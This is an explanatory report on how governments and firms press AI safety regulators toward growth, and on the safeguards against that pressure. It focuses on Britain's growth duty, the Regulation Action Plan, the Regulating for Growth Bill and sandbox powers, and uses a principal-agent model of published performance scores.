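# Growth Pressure on AI Safety Regulators and the Safeguards Against It

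## How growth pressure reaches a safety regulator, and the four kinds of safeguard

AI safety regulation is public policy meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. It works through rules for the firms that build or use AI, and through public bodies that test models, license products or enforce the rules. Most of the specialised bodies are new. Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023 (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*), and the European Union launched its AI Office a few months later. The governments behind these bodies also want AI to raise growth, and can press the bodies to be less cautious. Growth pressure is action by ministers, legislators or firms to make a regulator give more weight to economic growth and less to caution. Regulators of nuclear power, medicines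 and banks have faced it for decades.

The timing of gains and harms creates steady pressure to loosen safety rules. When a government loosens one, people soon see the gains, such as a product on sale, a building site or a jump in a share price. The harm that the rule would have prevented is uncertain and may arrive years later, under a different government. If the rule stays and works, nobody ever sees that harm. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes President Donald Trump as bristling at anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he regards as an engine of the American stock market. The market produces new figures every working day, but there is no comparable measure of prevented harm. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government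 body that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. If the developers fixed them, this prevented some attacks, but there is no way to count how many.

Growth pressure can still be proper, because choosing policy priorities is the job of elected governments. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a book on regulators' autonomy from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concedes this. Caution also does harm that is just as hard to see, such as delaying a patient's treatment or preventing a firm from starting. Regulators whose staff are blamed for accidents but get no credit for useful products have a constant incentive to refuse too much, and British ministers have recently based a policy on this complaint. But a government cannot assume that its voters agree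 with it in a given case. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. Wiblin favours stronger rules, and people who answer a poll do not have to bear the effects of a slowdown. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure from Washington merely reflects what the public wants.

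### Pressure without capture, and capture without pressure

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the interests of the firms it oversees against the public interest. Critics often say that industry has captured a lenient regulator, but leniency alone does not establish capture. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, he held that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, sets two conditions for capture. The policy outcome must be contrary to the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have produced it. Capture therefore excludes bad policies that ministers devised without industry influence and good policies that resulted from lobbying.

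Growth pressure can weaken a safety regulator even when industry has not captured it. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. Eight years earlier a fire at another block, Lakanal House, had killed six, and the inquest had called for changes to the building rules. The public inquiry into Grenfell found that in the years between, the government's deregulatory agenda dominated thinking in the department in charge, so that it "ignored, delayed or disregarded" even matters affecting the safety of life. The Independent's *Deregulation drive meant safety concerns ‘ignored’ before Grenfell* also reports that Lord Pickles, the former secretary of state, told the inquiry it would have been "ludicrous" for civil servants to think the policy covered building safety. The inquiry's finding concerns pressure from ministers on their own officials, and it does not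 depend on any firm having asked for that pressure. If Pickles is right about what he intended, the case is more worrying, because a general push for fewer rules affected fire safety without anybody ordering it to.

Capture can also work against growth. In the classic version, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that the leading labs could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection agency, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned of "moat digging". There is no evidence that the request was a ploy,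 but if it had been one and had worked, the result would have been capture with less competition and probably slower growth.

The two problems call for different remedies. Limits on lobbying do nothing about a minister who sincerely believes the rules are too tight, and protecting an agency's head from ministers does little if that head accepts whatever the industry says.

### How AI companies press their case

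In practice the two often come together, because the growth argument is the companies' best. The study by Wei and colleagues is early evidence of how they use it. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were one serving and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three from European think tanks and one from a British think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industries influence policy, drawn from the social science literature, and asked what was missing and which entries mattered most in AI policy at the time. The interviewees mentioned six channels most often.

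| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems, arguments and measures policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, work through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding and computing resources that shape what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only the flattering ones |
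| Status | 7 | Policymakers' deference to executives and to people who build AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events, ties with journalists |

Donations and gifts, the channel that outsiders might expect at the top, came up as important in only four interviews.

The content of the agenda-setting matters more here than its rank. Interviewees reported companies making growth arguments to policymakers: that regulation would lose the United States a race with China, that AI developers were too important to the economy to interfere with, and that policymakers had to choose between safety and innovation. When a minister repeats these arguments, an observer cannot tell from the words alone whether the minister weighed them and found them sound or absorbed them while socializing with industry. The interviewees disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14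 different goals for AI regulation, with preventing harm mentioned in 15 interviews and innovation in three. Most feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most also did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against reading their work as a claim that it had.

The 17 interviews show how widely a belief was shared among well-placed people, nearly all of them outside the industry. They do not show that any channel changed a policy, because the study counted mentions and the researchers gave interviewees a list of channels to choose from. The sample was also not random. The study looked only for harmful influence, so it could not have found that companies' advice improved a rule. In early 2024, no authority in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing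 rules on general-purpose AI, so the interviewees could say little about pressure on enforcement.

Later work fills some of the gaps. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tactics into 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles. The paper also has a separate category for officials who adopt the industry's framing. Its numbers should be treated with caution because the two annotators of each article, working separately, chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. A quarter of the articles also came from a collection that the researchers had built around the subject. The researchers say the study does not measure how much capture there is.

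In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies overwhelm American agencies with technical evidence. They examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. So, at least in public comments, companies do not gain an advantage by supplying more information. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert brought up information overload. It is unknown whether the citations influenced any regulator, because many of the proposals never became rules.

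Money is the channel that has visibly grown. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to the news site Sludge (2026). Super PACs (political committees that may spend without limit on elections) focused on AI had put $43.3 million into congressional races by mid-July 2026, according to data from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets reported by the public radio station WYSU (2026). Some of the AI money backs stricter rules, so the total overstates the push for looser ones. Even so, donations would probably rank higher in an interview study repeated today.

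### Six routes to the regulator

Whoever starts it, pressure has to reach the regulator somewhere. Six routes matter most.

The broadest is the mandate, the purposes and duties that a law or government order gives a regulator, and their ranking. A legislature can add growth to the list or rank it higher. A minister who lacks the votes for that can issue a strategic steer, a formal statement of the priorities the regulator should follow that stops short of an order in a particular case. Either step shifts the balance toward growth in every later decision without anyone interfering in an individual one.

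A government can influence a regulator by appointing and dismissing its head. If it picks someone sympathetic, it has to give few instructions afterwards, and if it dismisses one head, it warns the next. The OECD considers nomination, when somebody draws up the list of candidates, the critical moment, which is earlier than most observers place it.

A government can also put pressure on a regulator by cutting its budget or attaching conditions to it, without making any argument about safety. An agency with fewer inspectors inspects less and decides more slowly, and the delays then become evidence that it obstructs business. Of the 48 regulators in 26 countries that the OECD surveyed, 88% received their budgets one year at a time, which gives governments a chance to apply this pressure every year. Most of those surveyed regulated energy, transport, water or communications, but the OECD expects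 the same questions to arise for other kinds of regulator.

A fourth route is to hold back publication. Ministers can delay a report, insist on approving it first, or leave it unreleased. This carries little political risk, because the public won't object to the absence of a warning it never knew about.

Growth pressure also reaches regulators more subtly through performance indicators, the published measures by which others judge their work. Days taken to reach a decision and licences granted are easy to count, but accidents averted are not. If ministers set targets only for what they can count, a regulator's staff will learn to be quick, and the agency will take on the timing problem that began with politicians.

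Finally, a government can bypass the regulator by rewriting or postponing the law. Postponement is politically easy because the law stays on the books and nobody has to speak against its purpose. An agreement without legal force can also take the place of a law that might otherwise have passed. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord on AI regulation with Trump. AP reports that the accord left open the possibility of later rules but consisted largely of voluntary measures.

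Firms contact regulators directly, but they can also use all of these routes indirectly, by pressing a minister or member of parliament who then presses the agency. The OECD considers this harder to deal with than open lobbying, and notes that some regulators have responded by making the pressure public.

### Four kinds of safeguard

The safeguards fall into four kinds, each of which works better against some routes than others. The OECD's *Best Practice Principles* for regulators cover similar safeguards under the headings of role clarity, undue influence, funding and performance evaluation, and have three further headings on governing boards, accountability and engagement.

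The first safeguard is the regulator's legal mandate. If a statute puts safety first and makes growth a secondary objective (one the regulator pursues only as far as is compatible with its primary aim), a minister cannot lawfully reverse that order by issuing guidance, and a new head of the regulator has the same duties as the last. A vague mandate protects much less, because if a law lists safety, innovation and competitiveness without ranking them, the regulator can change its policy completely and still comply.

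Independence is meant to stop politicians from dismissing regulators, giving them orders in individual cases or suppressing their findings. It commonly includes operational independence, which is a regulator's power to decide individual cases and publish findings without a politician's approval, and removal protection, which is a rule that a president or minister may dismiss the head of an agency only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, argues that agencies have such features in different degrees, and that it is useful to ask how much political pressure the features can withstand together. When one feature weakens, Jamison wants more specific statutes, stricter procedure and fuller disclosure to make up for it.

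Jamison wants regulators to be independent for the sake of growth. Governments are tempted to change the rules once firms have invested, a problem economists call time inconsistency, and investors who foresee this will hold back. A regulator that politicians cannot easily influence makes the promise of stable rules believable. This argument applies only partly to safety. The owner of a half-built data centre gains from a stable rule, but would often gain more from a looser one. Investors will reliably support an independent regulator when the threat is a sudden tightening. When the threat is a loosening, the people whom the rule protects have to defend it, and they are usually less organised and may not know that they are at risk.

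Funding safeguards protect a regulator from pressure applied through its budget. Levy funding pays for a regulator through charges on the firms it regulates instead of from the government budget, so a finance minister has less to cut, but it may also give those firms influence over the regulator. The OECD concludes that the source of the money matters less than how it is determined, granted and spent. A fee set at the wrong level can leave a regulator underfunded or open to capture, and a tax-funded agency with a budget fixed for several years may be better protected than one that depends on an annual grant or a levy that ministers reset at will.

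Ministers can use indicators to reward speed, but indicators can also serve as a safeguard for caution if the published measures include safety and someone other than the minister chooses them. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Principles for the Governance of Regulators* asks regulators to measure their outputs and make the data available to all, which at least lets outsiders notice when a regulator has changed course. But safety is hard to measure. A central bank can publish the inflation rate, while a regulator that succeeds by preventing catastrophes has to use substitutes such as tests completed, flaws found and flaws fixed, and it can improve most of those numbers without making anyone safer.

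These safeguards can block the less public ways of weakening a regulator, so that a government that wants less caution has to say so openly and find the votes to change the law. None of them stops a legislature that is determined to do so.

### Regulators and testing bodies

All of this assumes there is a regulator, and in AI there often isn't one. The OECD defines a regulator as an entity authorised by statute to use legal tools, imposing obligations through functions such as licensing, inspection and enforcement. Unlike a regulator, a testing body can't forbid anything; it can only examine a product and report what it found. Most national AI safety institutes are testing bodies. Araujo and colleagues list the absence of regulatory powers among the defining traits of the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan. They treat the European Union's AI Office, which does regulate,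 as a separate kind of institution. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have since set up bodies like the British one.

Officials elsewhere in government may then hold the power to forbid and use it under laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed another developer, OpenAI, to limit a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. No regulator with a ranked mandate made these decisions, so no one could check the restrictions or their removal against a regulator's duties.

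Fewer of the six routes apply to a testing body. It grants no licences, so nobody needs to pressure it for one. It has little besides its findings, so it is most vulnerable to pressure over what it publishes, its funding and what it chooses to test. It also depends on access to the product, which a regulator can demand by law. The British institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it could not compel access when the White House asked the leading American labs in September 2026 to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write.

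## British ministers, the growth duty and AI

Britain has no dedicated AI regulator. The AI Security Institute is only a testing body, and the agencies that oversee medicines, workplaces, communications and personal data each deal with AI in their own field. The government intends to keep this arrangement. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a minister in the business and technology departments, told the House of Lords that the government wanted regulators to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers who want British rules on AI to be less cautious therefore have to influence dozens of existing regulators at once. Their main legal tool is the growth duty, which predates the AI boom.

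### What the growth duty requires

The growth duty legally requires listed British regulators to have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth. Ministers announced in December 2012 that they would consult on such a duty, according to *Regulating for growth* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The duty became law in the Deregulation Act 2015. Oliver Letwin, then minister for government policy, had called it "probably the single most important clause in the Bill", according to a peer who quoted him in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2014). The Act named no regulators, so the duty bound nobody until a further order listed them. The duty took effect on 29 March 2017.

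Before acting, a regulator under the growth duty must consider how its choice would affect growth, and must bear in mind that it should intervene only when necessary and in proportion to the problem. The duty does not dictate the outcome, so the regulator may still put safety first. For example, a workplace safety regulator complies if it weighs what it would cost a manufacturer to keep an AI-controlled robot off the factory floor, then keeps the robot off anyway because it might injure somebody. If the regulator never considered the cost, the manufacturer could challenge the decision in court. Judges would ask whether the regulator had genuinely considered growth, but would normally let it decide how much growth should count.

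In May 2024 the government extended the duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water. New guidance issued with the extension lists seven drivers of growth, including innovation, skills and environmental sustainability, and seven "behaviours of smarter regulation". Bank supervisors remained exempt from the duty because they have their own secondary growth objective.

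For most of the time the growth duty has existed, nobody checked whether it had any effect. Ministers have had the power since 2016 to make regulators report on the duty every year, but they have never used it. The business department did no monitoring between 2017 and 2023. When it asked for voluntary returns in 2024, 18 of about 60 regulators sent complete ones. The department also could not produce a correct list of the bodies covered by the duty. Of the 62 it named to the auditors, one no longer existed and ten replied that the duty did not apply to them.

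### A new chair and an Action Plan

In 2025 ministers began to put stronger pressure on regulators. On 21 January Marcus Bokkerink stepped down as chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, because ministers wanted someone who would do more for growth. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said openly that it was time for a chair who shared the government's direction. Doug Gurr, who had run Amazon's British business, replaced him as interim chair.

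The authority is not a safety regulator, though it had been examining partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. The episode matters more as a signal to the heads of other agencies. Protection against removal does little for a chair who agrees to go, because ministers then don't have to state or prove a cause. Appointing a former Amazon executive also invited the charge that industry had captured the authority, but a government that wants a growth-minded chair can choose one without a company suggesting it. Ministers later gave the authority a strategic steer on growth as well. In the UK government's October 2025 press release, *Growth placed at the heart of regulators’ remit*, they credited such changes with raising business confidence.

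In March 2025 the Treasury published its Action Plan for regulation. The plan covers all regulators but singles out a group (now 16) as key to growth, including the regulators of medicines, workplace safety, personal data and communications. Its headline target is to cut the administrative burden of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of the Parliament. This burden includes only the cost of showing compliance. For example, it includes a landlord's fee for an energy certificate but not the cost of insulating the house. A regulator could therefore meet its share of the target by shortening forms, without relaxing any safety standards.

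The target also leaves out building safety rules, whose administrative burden the housing ministry puts at between £1.1 billion and £1.7 billion a year. The government excluded them because it had promised to review the guidance on building regulations in response to the Grenfell inquiry. The exemption is in writing, which was not the case in an earlier deregulation drive.

Other parts of the plan address regulators' caution more directly. One of its three main actions is to "challenge" risk aversion. Secretaries of state must review each key regulator's performance twice a year, and the regulators must publish how quickly they handle applications. The plan also contained 60 pledges from regulators, about half of them already announced or under way. By July 2026 ministers had completed a first round of reviews, and a public dashboard showed the regulators' performance indicators, according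 to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). The regulators had also agreed "Growth Goals" with ministers. Several of these support the AI industry's infrastructure. Ofgem is to speed up electricity connections for data centres, and the Environment Agency is to simplify the rules on their back-up power.

### What the auditors found

In its January 2026 report, the National Audit Office examined the growth duty and the first ten months of the Action Plan. It surveyed 61 bodies in July 2025, and 56 (92%) replied. It also interviewed officials in the two lead departments, staff at 15 regulators and the teams in six departments that oversee regulators.

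Of the 56 regulators, 40 (71%) said they had done something differently because of the growth duty. The auditors asked those 40 what they had changed.

| Change reported | Share of the 40 regulators |
|---|---|
| Discussed the duty at board level | 60% |
| Changed governance arrangements | 38% |
| Changed decision-making criteria or internal reporting | 35% |
| Started a new activity | 35% |
| Introduced training | 35% |
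| Began external reporting | 33% |
| Set up a new team | 15% |
| Changed regulatory decisions | 13% |
| Stopped an activity | 8% |

The bottom of the table shows that, after the duty had been in force for eight years, five of the 56 regulators reported that it had changed a regulatory decision. The rest had mostly held discussions and revised procedures. Some of this may matter over time, and regulators told the auditors that growth had become more prominent in their culture. Ofgem said the duty contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid. But these are the regulators' own accounts, given while ministers were pressing them to show enthusiasm, and the auditors did not check them.

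The auditors also could not tell whether the duty had affected growth, because the departments had no data that would show it. Parliament had also given the duty little scrutiny. Regulators appeared before select committees 1,084 times between 2013 and 2025, and the growth duty came up in four hearings. Figueiredo (2026) similarly complained in *UK tech regulators strained by growth agenda ahead of shouldering more duties* that the two regulators closest to AI, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (which enforces data protection law), had yet to show that the growth agenda suited their work. Figueiredo also wrote that companies could not tell how the agenda would shape enforcement.

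The auditors' other main criticism is that ministers want regulators to be less risk-averse but had not asked departments to state their risk appetite, meaning how much additional risk they would accept and of what kind. In the report's example, a regulator relaxes the test of what mortgage borrowers can afford, so more people buy homes and more people later lose them. Without a stated risk appetite, a regulator told to take more risk must either guess how many repossessions are tolerable or carry on as before.

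The National Audit Office examined whether the government pursued growth competently. Its survey covered how regulators understood and implemented the duty and their relations with government, but not whether any had dropped an inspection or approved a product too early. The finding that few decisions changed is therefore only mild reassurance for people worried about safety, and it dates from before the pressure reached full strength.

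### The letter on AI

On 28 January 2026, a week after the audit report, technology secretary Liz Kendall and business secretary Peter Kyle wrote to regulators about AI in particular. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked each regulator to publish a plan by May 2026 and to report every year after that.

In the letter, the ministers wrote that people in Britain will adopt AI only if they are confident that it is safe, and they asked regulators to enable "safe adoption" in their sectors. Much of what they suggested for the plans would also be useful to a cautious regulator. They wanted guidance on how existing rules apply to AI, which firms and the public both lack. They also wanted approval processes that can handle products whose makers keep updating them after approval, which is hard for any regulator that certifies a product only once.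 Their other suggestions were to make anonymised or synthetic data available and to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which some legal rules are relaxed for approved firms.

The yearly report is less balanced. Regulators are to explain in it how their approach "has enabled innovation and growth driven by AI", with "transparent metrics", and to identify changes that would remove barriers to AI adoption. The ministers did not ask for a count of accidents, unsafe products withdrawn, or risks that existing rules fail to cover. Regulators may add these, but their staff are not required to gather evidence of harm, as they are for growth every year.

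The letter has no legal force of its own, but a regulator that ignored it would have to explain itself to a minister who reviews its performance twice a year and may have a say in who runs it next.

### The Regulating for Growth Bill

The government now wants to put more of this pressure into law through the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026). The bill has two main parts.

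One part of the government's plan would strengthen the growth duty by requiring regulators to "actively support" growth alongside their core responsibilities and report on how they did so. Ministers would gain a statutory power to issue strategic steers, which could define what growth means for each regulator. City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* reports that the government cited the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, as an example of a body that would receive "a clear, statutory mandate to prioritise growth". In the same sentence of its plan, the government promises not to undermine such bodies' core functions. Until Parliament has the text of the legislation, it is impossible to know which promise would take priority if the two conflicted.

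Chris Carr, who spent three years on proposals for a more ambitious bill on regulators, doubts in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (2026) that the stronger duty will change much. Carr points out that the growth duty is added to all of a regulator's other duties. Officials once tried to count the duties on Natural England, the conservation agency, and gave up at 400. Former chief executives of Ofwat and Ofgem told Carr that they had so many duties they could do more or less as they liked, because some duty would always justify it. If that is right, strengthening one duty among hundreds will not force a cautious regulator to change, although it will give a willing one a stronger justification for doing so. The steers could matter more than the duty, because a minister can revise them quickly and aim them at one regulator.

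The other part of the bill covers sandboxes. Many British regulators already run them, but usually within existing law. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) explains that the new powers would let the government "temporarily modify or disapply legislation" for approved firms. Officials would identify a law that hinders a product, and the government would then legislate for a sandbox. Firms would apply, agree the scope and safeguards, and sell or test the product in the live market under supervision for a limited time. If the trial went well, the government could legislate to make the change permanent.

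One of the first uses of these powers would be the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox spanning several sectors and regulators. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) invited evidence from October 2025 to January 2026, describing the lab as a way to deploy AI products "that current regulation hinders". The case for such powers is strongest where the law predates the technology. The Department for Business & Trade's July 2026 release, *UK to become world’s fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up*, gives the example of ships without crews, which fall under rules written on the assumption that every ship has a crew. A supervised trial would also produce evidence about safety that a ban could not.

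The bill is not yet law. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) says John Healey, who was chancellor by September 2026, promised that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027. In 2024 the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but no such bill has followed. Ministers now refer to the growth bill instead when asked about AI legislation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that when peers asked about it in July 2026, the minister mentioned the growth bill and the AI Security Institute.

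Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who campaigns for a general AI law, called the AI Growth Lab "an excellent intervention" in the March debate but objected to the government's approach. Each of the government's plans for AI needs an Act of Parliament, so Holmes asked why it did not bring forward one coherent bill that would serve citizens as well as investors. Baroness Lloyd replied that AI has too many different applications for a single bill, and that the lab exists for products that cross the boundaries between regulators. In a later debate, reported by Westminster Brief, Holmes called the government's approach "partial, piecemeal and voluntary". The complaint has force because the only part of the government's plans with a place in the legislative programme is the part that loosens rules.

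The sandbox power could also shift some lawmaking from Parliament to ministers. In Britain, powers that let ministers amend Acts of Parliament by order are called Henry VIII powers, after the king who ruled by proclamation. Parliament can reject these orders but very rarely does, and it usually cannot amend them. Carr thinks the bill may contain "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes it does, because Parliament has too little time to update every law that technology makes outdated. Electric scooters, for example, are still illegal on British public roads, years after the transport department proposed a bill to deal with them. A House of Lords committee that examines such powers took the opposite view of a recent product safety bill, repeatedly criticising it for giving ministers too much discretion.

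Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked Lloyd whether safety obligations would be among the rules that a sandbox could never modify. Lloyd answered that the powers would come with "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety". This is a promise about how ministers will use the powers, so it does not answer Russell's question about their limits. The government's July guide adds time limits, supervision and the ability to stop a trial if risks emerge, but it does not name any law that a sandbox cannot modify. A short list of such laws in the bill would settle the question and hinder the promoters of delivery robots and crewless ships very little.

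### What a published score does to a safety regulator

Much of the new pressure works through measurement, by means of the dashboard, the ministerial reviews and the yearly AI reports. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, sets out economists' standard account of what happens when only part of a job is measured. In their model, a principal (here the minister) wants an agent (here the regulator) to do two tasks but can measure the results of only one. The more strongly the principal rewards the measured task, the more effort the agent moves to it from the other.

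Suppose a regulator has 100 staff-days a month. An approval takes two days. A search for a hidden danger in a product already on sale takes five days, and one search in 50 finds something serious. Managers give 60 days to approvals and 40 to searches. Then ministers begin to publish the number of approvals, and the managers move 30 days from searches to approvals.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
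| Days spent on approvals | 60 | 90 |
| Approvals a month (the published score) | 30 | 45 |
| Days spent on searches | 40 | 10 |
| Searches a month | 8 | 2 |
| Serious dangers found a year, on average | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a month's searches find nothing | 85% | 96% |

The score has risen by half. The loss is very hard to notice because the searches usually found nothing before the change either. A minister looking at a typical month's figures would see 15 more approvals and no difference in the number of dangers found.

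The published score is 45 whether or not the public has gained, because it leaves out how much an approval is worth and how much harm is prevented by finding a serious danger. Suppose each approval is worth £20,000 to the public and finding a serious danger prevents £5 million of harm. The extra approvals are then worth £300,000 a month, but the six abandoned searches would have prevented £600,000 of harm on average, so the change makes the public worse off. If a serious danger would do only £2 million of harm, the searches would have prevented £240,000 of harm on average, and the managers were right to move the staff.

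Holmström and Milgrom derived how strong the reward for the measured task should be. In the simplest version of their model, with the second task impossible to measure, the best strength b is

b = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rvc)

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. k is the effort the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. The denominator reduces the reward when the agent dislikes risk (r), when luck affects the measure (v), and when extra effort quickly becomes burdensome (c). The numerator is what matters for regulators. With a fixed number of staff-days, k equals one, since every day spent on approvals is a day not spent searching. In the example, a day on approvals is worth £10,000. If a serious danger would cause £5 million of harm, a day of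 searching is worth £20,000. The numerator is then negative, and ministers would do better not to reward approvals at all. If the harm would be £2 million, a day of searching is worth £8,000, and a weak reward makes sense.

The model applies even if agents are not lazy or cynical. Inspectors who care about safety will keep searching without any reward for it, which is why a flat salary can produce better results than a bonus for only the task a manager can measure. The model also suggests remedies other than abolishing the score. Ministers could give the score less weight in their reviews, publish a measure of the searches beside it, or assign the two tasks to different people so that nobody can improve one number by neglecting the other task.

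British regulators do not earn bonuses for approvals, and their heads could lose their reputations if a product kills someone. The National Audit Office did not ask whether regulators had moved staff from searching for hazards to granting approvals, so the example describes a risk that nobody has yet measured. The conditions for it exist, though, because the Action Plan required key regulators to publish their performance against authorisation targets before the departments had any framework for weighing growth against risk.

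### The case that regulators are too cautious

The same model can support the opposite conclusion. Regulators get blame for accidents but little credit for approving useful products, so preventing accidents is in effect the measured task and approving useful products the unmeasured one. On this view, a regulator under no pressure from ministers will spend too many days on caution, and the published score corrects that bias.

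The fullest recent version of the argument is *Taming Leviathan* (2026), by John Kingman, a former senior Treasury official, and Shriti Vadera, a former minister. They argue that the bias comes from government itself, which "faces persistent pressure to regulate" whenever something goes wrong. A department has to fund its spending from a budget that the Treasury controls, but the cost of its rules falls on businesses, consumers and public services, spread so thinly that few people object. Ministers therefore treat rules as free, and new ones pile up without anybody adding up the total. Small firms suffer most, with the smallest spending around 18 times as long on compliance per employee as medium-sized ones.

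As evidence that regulation has built up, Kingman and Vadera point out that Britain has over 30% more regulators than in 2000, and that the number of words in force in Acts of Parliament rose by about 80% between 2000 and 2020. This growth doesn't show that there are too many rules, since an economy with online platforms and AI needs some that it did not need in 2000. Better evidence comes from the National Audit Office, which reports that British governments have launched at least ten initiatives to cut the cost of regulation since 2005. The one in force from December 2019 aimed to prevent any overall rise in the burden on business, but by August 2023 new regulations had added £17 billion a year to it. Even in the summer of 2025, with the Action Plan under way, about two-thirds of the new measures for which departments had worked out a cost would increase costs to business. If growth pressure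 were as powerful as its critics fear, the cost of regulation to business should have fallen.

Vitali and Marsh (2024), in *The Rise of the Regulators*, written for the think tank Policy Exchange, describe the same bias as a "risk aversion ratchet", in which officials can easily add a rule but have no incentive to remove one. Berman gives an example in *Regulation isn’t cost-free and not every problem can be fixed*. After Grenfell, the government required a second staircase in new residential towers above 18 metres. Berman writes that the government could produce no evidence that the rule would save lives, and that its own analysis put the costs far above the benefits. This case is a difficulty for the view that Grenfell shows ministers should never resist a safety rule.

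Excess caution can also make people less safe. Britain's new Building Safety Regulator has far exceeded its legal deadlines for approving work on tall buildings, including work to make dangerous ones safe. Robertson's *Time to take a Milei-style chainsaw to the nanny state* quotes Baroness Taylor of Bolton, who then chaired the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, as saying that "it does not improve safety to delay vital remediation". The same could happen with AI if a regulator delayed a reliable diagnostic system, leaving patients exposed to medical errors that the system could have prevented.

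Kingman and Vadera want the government to measure the full cost of regulation, including what firms spend to meet the substance of the rules, and to hold it at its July 2024 level. They would shrink regulators and their staff, create a statutory innovation office to run sandboxes, and set up a strong central body to challenge new rules from the start. Ministers acted on the last proposal within weeks. In November 2026 they appointed William Sargent to chair a restored Better Regulation Executive, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026).

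The cap on total costs is the proposal with the largest consequences for safety. It would force departments to look for old rules that no longer justify their costs, which they rarely do now. But the cap ignores benefits, so a rule that costs firms £100 million and prevents £1 billion of harm would use up as much of the allowance as an equally expensive rule that prevents nothing. The problem is worse for a new technology, because its safety rules are all new and each would need an offsetting cut elsewhere, however good it was. Kingman and Vadera also want reviews of whether major rules work, which would help, but only after a rule has been adopted.

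In May 2026, the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee found that regulators could not tell how ministers wanted them to trade growth against consumer and environmental protection. Its report, summarised in *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*, told the government to give regulators clear guidance and to "provide political cover where it wants a regulator to be more open to risk". Baroness Hayter, by then the committee's chair, said that the government itself had to take the difficult decisions, including how much risk the public should be exposed to.

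Political cover means that a minister says publicly, in advance, that a regulator should accept a certain risk, and then defends the regulator if the harm occurs. This would remove the main reason for excess caution, which is the fear of taking the blame alone. It would also stop ministers from taking credit for quick approvals while leaving the agency to take the blame for accidents. But the minister who promised the cover may have left office before the harm occurs, and the successor would have a strong incentive to blame the regulator. A written statement of which risk the regulator should accept, and how much of it, would at least remain on record after a change of minister.

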